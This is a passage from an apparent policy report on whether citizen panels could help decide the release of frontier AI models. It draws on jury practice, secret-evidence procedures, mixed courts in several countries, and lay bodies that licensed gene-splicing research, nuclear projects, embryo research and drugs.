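Requiring juries to give reasons helps appeal courts and may discourage jurors from deciding on a whim. Reasons also help people predict later decisions, though this matters less for juries because their verdicts set no precedent. The argument against requiring reasons is that twelve jurors may agree on a verdict for different reasons, so a single explanation would misdescribe how they decided. Whoever drafts the explanation also gains influence, and Spanish lawyers still argue about how much of the drafting the clerk should do. For a lay group, precise written questions seem the better compromise,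 because the answers show the steps in a decision without requiring members to write like judges.

### Secret evidence

All these checks work only if people can see the evidence. The government's tests of frontier models are classified, so a lay panel reviewing a model would face a problem that courts already face with secret evidence.

The American grand jury shows that ordinary people can work in secret. Between 16 and 23 citizens hear a prosecutor's evidence and decide whether it justifies a criminal charge. The jurors may not reveal what they heard, and a court can punish them for contempt if they do. To keep the evidence confidential, the grand jury also meets without a judge or defence lawyer, so nobody challenges the prosecutor. This makes its decisions less trustworthy than a trial jury's verdict. Grand juries have traditionally refused very few charges, though several in Washington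 refused some in 2025.

The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 is meant to preserve that testing. Congress passed it to deal with "graymail", in which a defendant threatens to reveal state secrets in court unless the government drops the case. A defendant who wants to use classified material must give notice, and the judge decides in a closed hearing whether it is relevant. The government may then offer a summary or admit certain facts instead of disclosing the material. The judge can accept this only if it leaves the defendant with "substantially the same ability to make his defense". If it does not, and the government still refuses to disclose the material, the judge can dismiss the charge.

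Under the security rules that accompany the Act, defence lawyers normally need a security clearance but jurors do not, even when the evidence they see is classified. English juries have heard secret evidence too. In 2014 and 2015, two London juries heard much of the terrorism case against Erol Incedal behind closed doors. The first could not agree whether he had been planning an attack, and the second acquitted him. Classified evidence therefore does not rule out laypeople, though governments may be more willing to trust twelve jurors with the details of one plot than with a method for testing every new AI model.

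Britain also uses security-cleared lawyers, called special advocates, in some immigration and civil cases that judges decide. The special advocate sees the secret material, argues for more of it to be disclosed and challenges the rest on behalf of the person it concerns. After seeing the secret material, the advocate normally needs permission to discuss the case with that person. This is a serious handicap because the person may be the only one who knows, for example, that a meeting had an innocent purpose. Britain's highest court ruled in 2009 that people subject to strict terrorism controls must be told enough about the allegations to answer them. Most of the special advocates told the government in 2011 that hearings using secret material were inherently unfair.

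Researchers have studied these arrangements far less than instructions or jury size, partly because the material is secret. Even an accurate summary may hide flaws in the evidence. If officials tell jurors that a test produced an alarming result but withhold the method, the jurors cannot notice that the test lacked a control group. An expert with security clearance and no stake in the result could check the full test for such flaws, but the jurors would have to take the expert's word.

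## What happens when laypeople and professional judges decide together?

Almost two-thirds of countries let laypeople decide at least some criminal cases, according to a survey that Hans and colleagues cite. In many of these countries, laypeople decide together with professional judges, or advise a judge who makes the final decision, instead of sitting as a separate jury. A government that did not want to hand a deployment decision to a citizen panel could copy either arrangement. The risk is that the laypeople will defer to the professionals.

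### Who can outvote whom

In a mixed court, lay and professional judges decide together, usually on both guilt and sentence, with one vote each. The voting rule matters as much as the number of laypeople.

| Court | Professionals | Laypeople | Votes needed to convict | Lay votes needed to block a conviction that every professional wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, less serious crimes | 1 | 2 | 2 of 3 | 2 |
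| Germany, serious crimes | 3 | 2 | 4 of 5 | 2 |
| Japan | 3 | 6 | 5 of 9, including a professional | 5 |
| Taiwan | 3 | 6 | 6 of 9, including a professional and a layperson | 4 |

(Some German courts for serious crimes sit with two professionals, and Japan has a smaller panel for simple cases.)

Laypeople hold only two of the five votes in a German trial for a serious crime, but together they can block a conviction. In Japan they hold six of the nine votes, yet three professionals who want to convict need to persuade only two of them. In both Japan and Taiwan, the six lay judges can acquit a defendant even if all three professionals disagree, but they can convict only if a professional joins them. A mixed panel on frontier models would need a similar rule on whether laypeople alone could block a release, approve one, or do neither.

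Japan chooses lay judges at random for a single trial, as does Taiwan, which introduced mixed courts in 2023. German lay judges serve for five years. Local communities are supposed to draw up the list of candidates, but Hans and colleagues report that in practice political parties propose the names, and that courts often reappoint people whose background and attitude resemble a judge's. Older men, civil servants and educated people are therefore overrepresented.

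### Do the professionals dominate?

Lay judges tend to have less influence than professional judges, even when their votes count equally. The presiding judge runs the trial and knows the law. In the studies that Hans and colleagues review, professionals are more active in court and dominate the deliberation, and lay judges rarely disagree with them. Rose (2017) adds in *Can Juries be Lost in Translation?* that lay judges may not see the same material as the professionals.

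Hans Zeisel and Gerhard Casper studied German mixed courts in 1972 and found that lay judges rarely influenced the verdict but had some influence on the sentence. This may be because a layperson can argue for three years in prison rather than four without challenging the professional judge's reading of the law or the evidence.

The Argentine province of Córdoba gives laypeople a much stronger position. Eight laypeople sit with three professional judges, a simple majority decides, and the presiding judge votes only to break a tie. Even so, more than three-quarters of verdicts there are unanimous. When the court splits, the laypeople tend to be more lenient than the professionals, as American jurors are.

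People who hear the same evidence often reach the same conclusion, so frequent agreement between lay and professional judges doesn't prove that the professionals dominate. American judges and juries agree in about three-quarters of criminal trials without conferring. A mixed court's final vote doesn't show whether its members agreed from the start or some gave way. If lay judges initially disagree with the professionals in 20 of 100 trials and give way in 15 of them, the final votes will show disagreement in 5 trials. The result would be the same if the lay judges had disagreed in only 5 trials and never given way.

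Lay judges generally say they feel respected and able to take part, though professionals sometimes press them to change their position. Norway replaced its last juries with mixed courts, and Norwegian judges and prosecutors argue that laypeople there speak up because the country is socially equal. Laypeople can outvote the professionals in these courts, but nobody has shown how often they do. The best evidence that professionals don't completely dominate lay judges comes from Gothenburg, Sweden, where the party that nominated a lay judge affected verdicts. But those lay judges came from political parties and may have been more confident than people drawn by lot.

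### Lay magistrates

In England and Wales, volunteer lay magistrates decide less serious criminal cases without a professional judge. They sit in groups of two or three and decide both guilt and sentence. A legal adviser answers their questions about the law and can join them when they deliberate, but has no vote. Lay magistrates and professional district judges together handle about 98% of criminal cases.

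Lay magistrates tend to punish more leniently than district judges, and Hans and colleagues attribute this mainly to the magistrates' greater focus on the individual offender. But as with juries, part of the difference could come from the number of people deciding, because a district judge normally sits alone.

Magistrates are also less typical of the public than jurors are. One description from the late 1980s called them white, middle-class and middle-aged, and later efforts to recruit a wider range of people have not made them representative. They have had to take training courses since the 1960s, which presumably helps them apply the law, but one critic warns that training could remove the community element that justifies having lay magistrates. A standing citizen panel on AI would face the same difficulty if its members served for years, because they would understand the evaluations better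 each time but gradually come to resemble the officials they were meant to check.

### Lay judges chosen for their knowledge

"Lay" in a mixed court usually means only that someone has no legal training. Norwegian judges can appoint expert lay judges for complex economic crimes, so an accountant might help decide whether transactions were fraudulent. Courts in Croatia, France and Germany want lay judges in juvenile cases to have relevant education or experience. In Austria's labour court, a professional judge sits with two lay judges, one representing employers and the other employees, so that their loyalties roughly balance.

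Expert lay judges could catch flaws in scientific studies that ordinary judges and jurors tend to miss. But they can also influence the court's other members in private, where neither side can correct a mistake, while an expert witness has to speak in open court, where the other side can reply. Rose cites a study of real American civil juries in which jurors with relevant expertise talked more than the others, though it was not clear that their views prevailed. An expert's influence might be greater in a mixed court, because the court has chosen that person as the authority on the subject.

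An AI evaluator on a panel of this kind would be a subject expert with a vote. The evaluator would help the panel interpret a model's test results, but would add little to its understanding of what ordinary citizens think of the risk.

### Japan after 2009

Japan introduced lay judges for serious crimes in 2009, after wrongful convictions in death penalty cases and criticism of a conviction rate close to 100%. The conviction rate has since stayed above 98%. In the first ten years, the new courts acquitted 104 defendants and sentenced 233 to life imprisonment and 37 to death, according to Nippon.com's *Japan Marks 10 Years Since Start of Lay Judge System*.

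The laypeople may have had little room to change verdicts. Japanese prosecutors avoid bringing cases they might lose, and defendants who confess still go to trial, so many trials concern only the sentence. We would expect a steady conviction rate if lay judges deferred to professionals, but also if nearly all the defendants were plainly guilty.

Sentencing changed more. A 2012 review by Japan's Supreme Court found that typical sentences had become longer for crimes such as sexual assault causing injury, while suspended sentences had become more common for crimes such as arson. Lay judges seem to have punished some crimes more severely while showing more mercy to offenders with a sympathetic explanation.

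Appeal courts have limited how far mixed courts can depart from past sentencing practice. In 2014 the Supreme Court reviewed the sentences of two parents whose abuse had killed their young daughter. Prosecutors had asked for ten years in prison for each parent, and the mixed court had imposed fifteen. The Supreme Court reduced the sentences to ten years for the father and eight for the mother, and required mixed courts to give concrete and convincing reasons for such a departure. In 2015 it let stand two appeal rulings that had replaced mixed courts' death sentences with life imprisonment. These rulings protect defendants from very different sentences for similar crimes, but they also restrict the community judgment that the reform was supposed to introduce.

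The reform also places a heavy burden on citizens. The average trial grew from 3.7 days in 2009 to 10.8 in 2018, and the share of people who declined to serve rose from 53.1% to 67%. The Japanese judiciary's *Voices of Experience* reports that in a 2025 survey of people who had served, 97.4% called it a good or very good experience, but the survey left out everyone who had declined.

### South Korea's advisory juries

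An advisory jury gives a verdict that the judge does not have to follow. South Korea has used such juries in criminal trials since 2008, partly because its constitution guarantees a trial by a judge. A judge who rejects the jury's verdict must explain why, according to The Blue Roof's *Jury Trial Becoming a Haven for Sex Offenders*. These trials produce two real decisions on the same evidence, whereas researchers elsewhere have had to ask judges what they would have decided.

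Jurors first discuss the case among themselves. If they cannot agree on guilt, the law requires them to hear the judge's opinion and then decide by simple majority vote. The judge may attend the discussion but may not vote. If the verdict is guilty, jurors discuss the sentence with the judge and give their opinions on it.

In June 2026, for example, a Korean court tried Lee Hwa-young, a former vice-governor of Gyeonggi province, whom prosecutors accused of lying when he told parliament about a drinking party in a prosecutor's office. The court wrote to about 500 people chosen at random. Of these, 53 came to the selection hearing, and the court picked seven jurors and five reserves. NewsTomato's *116 Hours in Court* (2026) reports that the trial lasted ten days, longer than any previous Korean jury trial, and that the jurors asked only one question, about a lie-detector test. They deliberated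 for nine and a half hours, until after three in the morning.

The jurors voted four to three to find Lee guilty of lying, and the court sentenced him to four months in prison. The jurors unanimously rejected a charge of illegal political funding, and the court acquitted him of it. They also favoured acquittal on a charge of abuse of power, but the court dismissed that charge without deciding whether he was guilty.

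The court said in its judgment that it needed to respect the jurors' opinion because lay participation was meant to increase the courts' democratic legitimacy and the public's trust in them, according to NewsTomato's report on Lee's appeal (2026). Lee's lawyer argues that convicting someone by a bare majority violates the presumption of innocence. Four of seven votes would fall short of the two-thirds that Germany and Taiwan require.

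### How often Korean judges and juries agree

Korean judges reached the same verdict as the jury in 93.1% of trials between 2008 and 2016, Shin Jong-cheol reported for the legal news site LawFact. Agreement rose from 87.5% in the first year to 92.5% in 2016. These figures are a decade old, and the system has since changed, at least in how many trials it handles.

Agreement also varied by court. In Cheongju, the judge followed the jury in all 66 trials. In Daejeon, judges departed from the jury in 24 of 161 trials, about twice the 11 expected from the national rate. Either the cases differed, or some judges were more willing than others to overrule a jury.

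When Korean judges and juries disagreed, the jury was more likely to favour acquittal, as in the United States. Rose expected powerful juries to acquit more readily than weak ones, and was intrigued to find that Korean juries were more lenient than judges even though their verdicts are only advisory.

The high agreement rate isn't just a result of frequent convictions. Rose cites early figures of 90% agreement and a conviction rate of about 80%. If judges and juries each convicted 80% of defendants at random, they would agree in 68% of trials (0.8² + 0.2²). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is then

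(0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.69

compared with about 0.4 in the American studies.

But Korean judges and juries influence each other, which American researchers tried to prevent. Korean judges know the jury's verdict when they decide, and if they disagree with it, they have the extra work of justifying their decision in writing. Judges also influence juries when a divided jury hears from the judge before voting. The Supreme Court of Korea (2024) says that the jury reaches its verdict independently of the judge, which is hard to reconcile with divided juries hearing from the judge first.

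A simple model shows how much this could matter. Let a be the share of trials in which judge and jury would agree without any influence, and d the share of the remaining disagreements that disappear because one side gives way. The observed agreement rate is

a + (1 − a) × d

If Korean judges and juries initially disagreed as often as American ones did in the 1950s, when the agreement rate was 78%, one side would have to give way in about 69% of disagreements to produce the Korean agreement rate of 93.1%. The Korean rate is consistent with this, but nobody knows whether it happens. Korean courts could find out fairly easily by having judges seal a provisional verdict before they hear from the jury.

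The agreement rate also depends on which cases reach a jury. A defendant has to ask for a jury, and the court can refuse. Na reports in *'In Dramas, Jury Verdicts Appear Often'... Significantly Reduced Citizen Participation Trials* that the share of jury trials fell from 2017 to 2021 as courts excluded more cases and defendants withdrew more requests. If courts tend to exclude cases in which they expect to disagree with a jury, the agreement rate in the remaining trials will be higher than it would otherwise be.

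### Appeals and sex crimes

Korean prosecutors can appeal against an acquittal. From 2008 to 2019, the appeal rate was 80.3% for jury trials and 63.5% for ordinary trials, according to Cho, in *So Byeong-cheol*. The Supreme Court gives unanimous juries some protection by requiring appeal courts to be especially cautious about examining new evidence after a unanimous acquittal, according to Daeryun Law's *Citizen Participation Trial*. Without such a rule, prosecutors could retry the case before professional judges and make the jury's work largely pointless.

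After five years, a review committee recommended that judges normally have to accept the jury's verdict and that jurors need a three-quarters majority to reach one. The jury is still only advisory, and its critics are now more concerned about acquittals for sex crimes. These are ten times as common in jury trials as in ordinary ones, according to Edaily's *Jury Trials Favour Sex Offenders* (2026), and some serving judges want to keep such cases away from juries as far as possible.

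The comparison could be very misleading. Suppose that nine in ten defendants in ordinary trials admit the crime, while every defendant who asks for a jury denies it. Even if judges and juries acquitted the same share of the defendants who denied it, the acquittal rate would be ten times as high in jury trials. The real share of confessions may be lower, and jurors may well hold prejudices about how rape victims behave. But in Korea a judge also had to approve each of those acquittals. It would be more informative to know how often judges overruled juries in sex-crime trials, and how often they acquitted only out of deference to the jury.

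### Musk v. OpenAI

An advisory jury also heard the most prominent American trial about an AI company. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI as a non-profit, accused the company and its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of breaking a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves by pursuing profit. He accused Microsoft of helping them. The trial began in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Nine jurors heard more than 20 witnesses over 11 days, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*.

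The verdict form covered Musk's claims and OpenAI's defences, including that he had sued too late. On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, the jurors unanimously found that he had. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) reports that they therefore did not need to decide separately whether Microsoft had helped in any wrongdoing. They also did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

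The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, dismissed the claims immediately, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding. She had twice refused to end the case on time-limit grounds, treating the issue as a factual dispute for the jury (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*). She also said she had always told the parties she would accept the verdict (Michigan Public, *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). So although the jury was legally only advisory, its verdict was close to binding in practice, and the judge's acceptance of it is weak evidence that she would have reached the same conclusion alone.

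Shari Diamond, one of the researchers who filmed the Arizona juries, told Bloomberg Law (*Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal*, 2026) that using a jury helps make the outcome legitimate, but that an advisory verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court. Musk said he would appeal.

The trial shows that laypeople can take part in a dispute over a leading AI company, but not that they can judge whether a model is safe. Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped the parties from presenting evidence about AI safety, and when jurors asked about it, she did not let the lawyers respond. She also barred the AI researcher Stuart Russell from using the word "extinction" in front of the jury. These limits were defensible in a case about a charitable trust, but they show that a judge who promises to accept the jury's answer still has a lot of power, because she decides which questions and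 evidence the jury may consider.

### Keeping the lay opinion separate

An American jury deliberates without a professional in the room, but nobody there can correct its misunderstandings of the law. In a mixed court, the professionals can correct a mistake at once, but the laypeople may never learn what they would have concluded on their own. To reduce the pressure on lay judges, German law has them vote before the professionals, with the presiding judge voting last. This helps only a little if the presiding judge has already argued for one side during the discussion.

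Lay magistrates make the decision themselves, but their training and long service make their judgment less typical of the public's. Expert lay judges can challenge a professional judge on the subject they know, but they also don't represent ordinary opinion.

Korea's arrangement leaves a public record of what the jury thought even when the judge rejects it, so outsiders can ask the judge to justify the difference. But the jurors don't have the power to decide the case. Rose expects people with little power to deliberate less seriously, though she notes that researchers haven't clearly shown this. Her prediction does not fit the jurors in Lee's trial, who argued until the early morning over a verdict that the court could have ignored.

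Brazil protects individual opinions most strictly. Its seven jurors answer questions about the case privately, without deliberating, and the majority decides. This prevents jurors from pressuring each other, but also from explaining the evidence to each other.

A court could have laypeople deliberate and vote alone, record the result, and then bring in the professionals for a joint decision. This would keep more of the benefits of both independence and discussion, and anyone could see how often the laypeople changed their minds. The first vote should probably be secret, because people may be reluctant to abandon a position they have taken publicly, even when a professional points out a mistake.

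## What happened when laypeople helped to license risky technology?

Deciding whether to release a frontier model is more like licensing a risky technology than like reaching a criminal verdict, but governments have seldom asked laypeople to help license such technologies. In the three best-known cases, groups of residents heard evidence from supporters and opponents and then advised a government.

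| | Cambridge, Massachusetts, 1976–77 | South Australia, 2016 | South Korea, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Could a type of genetic research harm public health in the city? | Under what circumstances, if any, could the state store other countries' nuclear waste? | Should the country finish two partly built reactors? |
| Members | 7 to 9 (accounts differ) | About 350 | 471 |
| Time | Two meetings a week for about four months | Six days over three weekends | 33 days, ending with a three-day meeting |
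| Answer | Allow it, with extra conditions | Two-thirds said under no circumstances | 59.5% said yes |

South Australia and South Korea chose members by lottery, a method called sortition. Cambridge's city manager picked the members himself. No law required any of the three governments to follow the advice.

### Gene splicing in Cambridge

Recombinant DNA research joins genes from different organisms, for example by putting a human gene into bacteria. When biologists developed the technique in the early 1970s, some feared that altered bacteria could escape and spread disease. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, published safety guidelines with four levels of laboratory containment, from P1 to P4. Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory in densely populated Cambridge, and several of its biologists objected.

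Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who enjoyed fighting Harvard, held two public hearings. The city council then voted 5–4 to pause P3 and P4 experiments for three months, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The left-wing group of scientists that published it had helped to raise the alarm. The council later extended the pause.

According to the letter announcing Cambridge's review board (City of Cambridge, 1976), the city manager, James Sullivan, decided against mixing supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the partisans would spend their time trying to win over the rest. He also rejected a panel of biologists, because biologists were the people in dispute and he doubted he could find any without a settled view. He chose residents instead, including a nun, a structural engineer, a former mayor, a public health nurse and an infectious disease doctor. None of them did this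 kind of research, but they were not a cross-section of the city either. Nor did Sullivan keep out partisans altogether, since one later member, the academic Sheldon Krimsky, sympathised with Science for the People.

The board ran itself like a jury and heard arguments from both sides, according to a fiftieth-anniversary article in Cambridge Day. Unlike jurors, though, its members could hire consultants and request documents from Harvard and MIT, and *A Controversy On Tape* describes them cross-examining the experts themselves.

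Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, writes that the board wanted proof of safety "beyond all reasonable doubt". Taken literally, that threshold would have ruled out almost any new research, since nobody could prove that an accident would never happen. The board still recommended allowing P3 research, under conditions that made an accident less likely or less harmful. P3 experiments had to use a weakened strain of bacteria that rarely survives outside a laboratory. Institutions had to train their staff, check them for escaped organisms and put a community representative on their safety committees.

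The council wrote these conditions into law by nine votes to none. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) also banned experiments that the NIH considered riskier, set a fine of $200 a day for violations and created a permanent committee to review every proposal.

Scientists on both sides respected the board's work. George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, praised its "sober judgement", and his colleague Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, was also impressed, as Dalton reported in *DNA, Eventually*. Meselson's one reservation was that the rule about weakened bacteria would have been strict enough for P4 experiments. The board had taken that rule from a University of Michigan study, so its members only had to recognise a good safety measure and decide that it was worth the trouble.

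The conditions had drawbacks. The virologist David Baltimore complained that Cambridge forbade work that the NIH allowed. The chemist Walter Gilbert, who feared delays, took an important cloning experiment to Britain. Cambridge Day reports that recombinant DNA has caused no known public health crisis anywhere. This suggests that the early fears were excessive, although the safety rules that laboratories followed throughout may also have helped prevent a crisis.

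Strict rules did not drive the industry away either. About 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits in Cambridge. Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, argue that the city's ordinance, then the most restrictive in the country, helped the industry settle there. Scheffler found some support for this in the records of Biogen, which looked for a site in 1980. Its managers thought that Cambridge had already settled its dispute over the technology, while the surrounding cities were unpredictable. The Genetics Institute, another new company, tried Somerville and then Boston, which had no rules, and found residents worried in both. But Biogen's scientific advisers also insisted on being near Harvard or MIT, and the presence of those universities may explain more of the industry's growth than the ordinance does.

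The city's oversight was also fragile. In 1978 the council accidentally repealed its own ordinance, and the city noticed only when Biogen asked about opening a laboratory. By 1979 the review committee had lost so many members that it could barely function. At the hearings on Biogen's plans, a former member of the citizens' board said that she and her neighbours were "very, very frightened", despite the months she had spent studying university laboratories.

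In Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI*, the historian Luis Campos links the Cambridge hearings to current debates about AI. But Cambridge regulated a few laboratories at known addresses, where an inspector could close a room. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

### Two unfinished reactors in South Korea

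Moon Jae-in promised during his 2017 presidential campaign to scrap the Shin-Gori 5 and 6 reactors, which were almost 30% complete. After he won, work stopped for three months while a citizen panel considered whether to finish them. Moon said his government would follow the result "no matter what" (Jung, 2017, *Shin-Kori reactor construction gets go-ahead*), so the panel's advice was binding in practice if he kept his word.

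According to Participedia, an online collection of public participation projects, the organisers surveyed 20,000 people, of whom 5,981 were willing to take part. They drew 500 of these at random, balancing the group by sex, age and initial opinion of the reactors. Balancing by opinion prevented either side from gaining a majority just because its supporters were keener to volunteer, but it could not remove every difference between volunteers and the 70% who did not volunteer.

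Each member received a 70-page book. A government-appointed committee wrote the background chapters, and supporters and opponents of the reactors each wrote a chapter making their case. The supporters' chapter came first in half of the copies and second in the rest. Nuclear experts checked the numbers in these chapters, but nobody checked the other claims. Members also watched recorded lectures from both sides before they met for three days in October. There, each small group could ask each side one question, which the side had two minutes to answer.

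Many members complained that an hour was too short for nine or ten people to discuss a topic, especially when they had to spend part of it agreeing on their question. The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017) adds that the process gave too little consideration to people living near the reactors. Ulsan, the nearest large city, had a little over 2% of South Korea's population, so a proportional sample of 471 would include only about 11 of its residents.

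Of the panel, 59.5% wanted to finish the reactors and 53.2% wanted the country to reduce its use of nuclear power over time, so at least 12.7% must have wanted both (59.5 + 53.2 − 100). A person can consistently hold both views, because past spending makes a reactor cheaper to complete. Suppose a reactor would cost 100 to build and produce benefits worth 90, so it is not worth starting. Once the builders have spent 30, that money is gone either way, and finishing the reactor costs another 70 for benefits still worth 90.

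Moon accepted the result and asked supporters of his campaign promise to do the same, according to World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision*. He also said his government would build no more reactors. His promise to respect the panel did not bind later governments, which reversed the policy against new reactors. Construction of two more reactors began in May 2025 and May 2026, the World Nuclear Association's *South Korea* reports, and the state nuclear company selected sites for others in June 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Sites selected for Korean nuclear new build* (2026).

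The panel considered whether the country should finish the two reactors, but experts at the nuclear safety regulator still decided whether they could run safely. The regulator had licensed construction in 2016, before the panel existed, and did not let the first of the two reactors operate until December 2025, according to World Nuclear News' *Third unit at Korea's Saeul plant starts up*. Decisions about AI could be divided the same way if evaluators could stop an unsafe model even after a citizen panel had approved it.

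### Nuclear waste in South Australia

In May 2016 a royal commission, a formal public inquiry, recommended that South Australia pursue a business storing and disposing of used nuclear fuel from abroad. The government asked a first jury of 50 people which parts of the commission's report everyone needed to discuss. The government then held more than 200 public sessions and convened a second, larger jury to consider whether the state should pursue the business.

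World Nuclear News' *Citizens' Jury says no to South Australian waste disposal* reports that this jury heard more than 100 witnesses, including economists, safety experts and Aboriginal representatives. The jury had six days. Even if it had listened for seven hours a day without stopping for discussion, each of 100 witnesses would have had only about 25 minutes.

Two-thirds of the jurors opposed storing nuclear waste in South Australia under any circumstances. Their report raised concerns about economics, safety, trust and the lack of consent, particularly from Aboriginal elders, according to The New Daily's *SA citizen's jury vote against storing nuclear waste* (2016).

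Premier Jay Weatherill at first suggested that the debate was not over, because he had to consider the views of the whole community. But the leader of the opposition declared the plan dead the following week, and Weatherill said the same in 2017, according to an article on the activist website linksunten. The jury's advice had no legal force, and it is hard to know whether the opposition's resistance would have ended the plan even without that advice.

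### Why the two nuclear panels reached different answers

The Korean panel had to choose between finishing the reactors and abandoning them and losing a large investment, whereas the South Australian panel could say no and lose only possible future income. The words "if any" in the South Australians' question also made outright refusal an obvious answer. A question such as "What conditions should the state set for storing nuclear waste?" would probably have produced more conditions and fewer refusals, but it would have assumed that the state should store the waste, which was the point in dispute.

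The projects also differed. South Korea already depended on nuclear power, and the reactors would supply electricity to the panel members themselves. South Australia had no nuclear power stations and would have accepted other countries' waste, which stays dangerous for many thousands of years, in return for forecast revenue.

Trust in the convener may also have mattered. Moon had campaigned against the reactors, so supporters of nuclear power might have suspected a trick, but he had publicly promised to accept the result even if he disagreed with it. In South Australia, the government that convened the jury had also set up the inquiry that recommended the waste project. InDaily's *Nuclear citizens' jury* (2016) describes the jurors' report as showing a lack of faith in the inquiry's concept. A juror who doubted the state's competence had a good reason to vote no, because the state would have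 had to manage the waste safely for generations.

Both panels decided against their convener's apparent preference. Moon wanted to stop the reactors, and Weatherill's government was exploring the waste project. This is some evidence that a government can't get the answer it wants just by organising the panel.

South Australia's selection method may have favoured opponents. World Nuclear News' *Facts alone do not convince South Australians* argues that the jury was not truly random because it was weighted towards people who opted in. World Nuclear News speaks for the nuclear industry, which had lost the vote, but the criticism is reasonable. South Korea also relied on volunteers, but it balanced them by their initial opinions.

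There were only two panels, and they differed in so many ways that nobody can tell which difference decided the result. A later Korean case shows at least that panels do not always reject nuclear waste. In 2020, 81.4% of a panel of residents supported more storage for used fuel at a nuclear plant in Gyeongju. Opponents called the process invalid because it left out people in neighbouring Ulsan, according to Asia Business Daily's *Review Committee "81.4% Support in Resident Vote"*. A citizen panel on a frontier model would have even more difficulty including everyone at risk, since those people might live anywhere in the world.

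Cambridge, Shin-Gori and South Australia are also famous partly because people write more about panels that settled a dispute or stopped a project than about panels that a government ignored. Anyone who judges citizen panels by their best-known examples will probably overestimate their influence.

### A permanent authority with a lay majority

Companies release new AI models every few months, so a panel that disbands after one decision is less useful than a permanent one. Britain has given laypeople a permanent part in licensing through the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which began work in 1991. It licenses fertility clinics and research on human embryos outside the body. Its decisions are binding, and creating or using such embryos without the required licence is a crime.

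The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 bars doctors, and anyone who has worked with human embryos or helped to fund research on them, from serving as the authority's chair or deputy chair. People with these backgrounds must make up at least a third but fewer than half of the other members. If there are 12 other members, 4 or 5 must be specialists, so laypeople hold 9 or 10 of the 14 seats.

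These members are lay only in that they come from outside the field. Ministers appoint them, often from professions such as law or academia, and they serve for several years. Like England's lay magistrates, they gain experience but are less typical of the public than people chosen by lottery.

Parliament settled some of the hardest moral questions itself. For example, researchers may not keep an embryo for more than 14 days, and the authority cannot waive that limit. Within such limits, the authority's members have had to make difficult judgments. In 2001 they agreed in principle that parents could choose an embryo whose tissue would match a sick child's, so that the baby could become a donor, but only if the embryo itself was at risk of an inherited disease. In 2002 they refused a family whose son's illness was not inherited, and in 2004 they dropped the requirement. Members could rely on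 medical expertise to judge how risky the embryo test was, but not to decide whether it was acceptable to test an embryo only for a sibling's benefit.

The authority can also deal with new science. In September 2015 Kathy Niakan, a biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, applied to edit genes in human embryos. The authority had outside scientists review the application and announced its approval in February 2016. Niakan still needed approval from an ethics committee, and the law forbade placing the embryos in a woman.

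British scientists have done a great deal of embryo research under this system, so a lay majority does not necessarily lead to a ban. Because specialists ran no comparable authority, nobody knows whether one would have decided differently. Parliament had also given the members a detailed law to apply, which members of an American authority for frontier models would lack unless Congress wrote one.

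### Nuclear boards and drug committees

American law gives laypeople a much smaller role in licensing nuclear power stations. In 1962 Congress allowed the government to use three-member licensing boards, each with one expert in legal procedure and two members with technical or other relevant qualifications. The boards hear licensing disputes, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can review their decisions.

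Residents near a proposed reactor can join the licensing case as parties, but they have no vote. To join, they must show that the decision could affect them and identify a specific fault in the application, supported by facts or expert opinion. A resident might get a hearing by arguing that an emergency plan underestimates traffic, but not by saying that the town does not want a reactor. These rules keep hearings focused, but they put people who can't afford lawyers and experts at a disadvantage.

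Expert boards do sometimes refuse licences. In January 1984 a board denied an operating licence to the nearly finished Byron nuclear plant in Illinois because it lacked confidence in the quality checks on the construction work. An appeal board ordered further hearings, and the company won its licence later that year. Like the Korean panel, the Byron board considered a project on which a company had already spent heavily, but it could ask only whether the plant met safety requirements, not whether the region needed nuclear power.

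The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, consults committees of outside experts about some difficult applications. Most members are doctors, scientists or statisticians. Drug committees also usually have a consumer representative, who can vote, and an industry representative, who cannot. The committee hears from the company, FDA staff and members of the public, typically in a single day. It then votes in public, but the FDA does not have to follow the result.

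The FDA usually follows the advice of its committees. Daval and colleagues (2023) found that its decisions matched 88% of committee votes on drugs from 2010 to 2021. The agency approved 97% of the new drugs that committees supported, but also a third of those they opposed. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) found that the FDA departed from committee advice more often, 22% of the time, between 2008 and 2015, and that most of these decisions were stricter than the advice. The two studies covered different years and used different methods to count decisions, so they leave uncertain whether the FDA tends to be stricter or more lenient than its advisers. As with Korean judges and juries, a high agreement rate does not show how much the advice influenced the decisions.

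The FDA's best-known departure from a committee's advice was its approval of aducanumab, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug. In November 2020 the FDA asked the committee whether one successful trial could count as the main evidence that the drug worked, given that a second trial had failed. Ten members said no, one was uncertain and none said yes. The FDA still approved the drug in June 2021, because it reduced a protein in the brain that might contribute to the disease. Three committee members resigned in protest, and in 2024 Biogen announced that it was abandoning the drug.

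The dispute was about both what the trials showed and how much proof to demand. Someone with a fatal disease and no good treatment might accept a drug with a 20% chance of working, while a statistician might want near certainty that it works before the FDA approves it.

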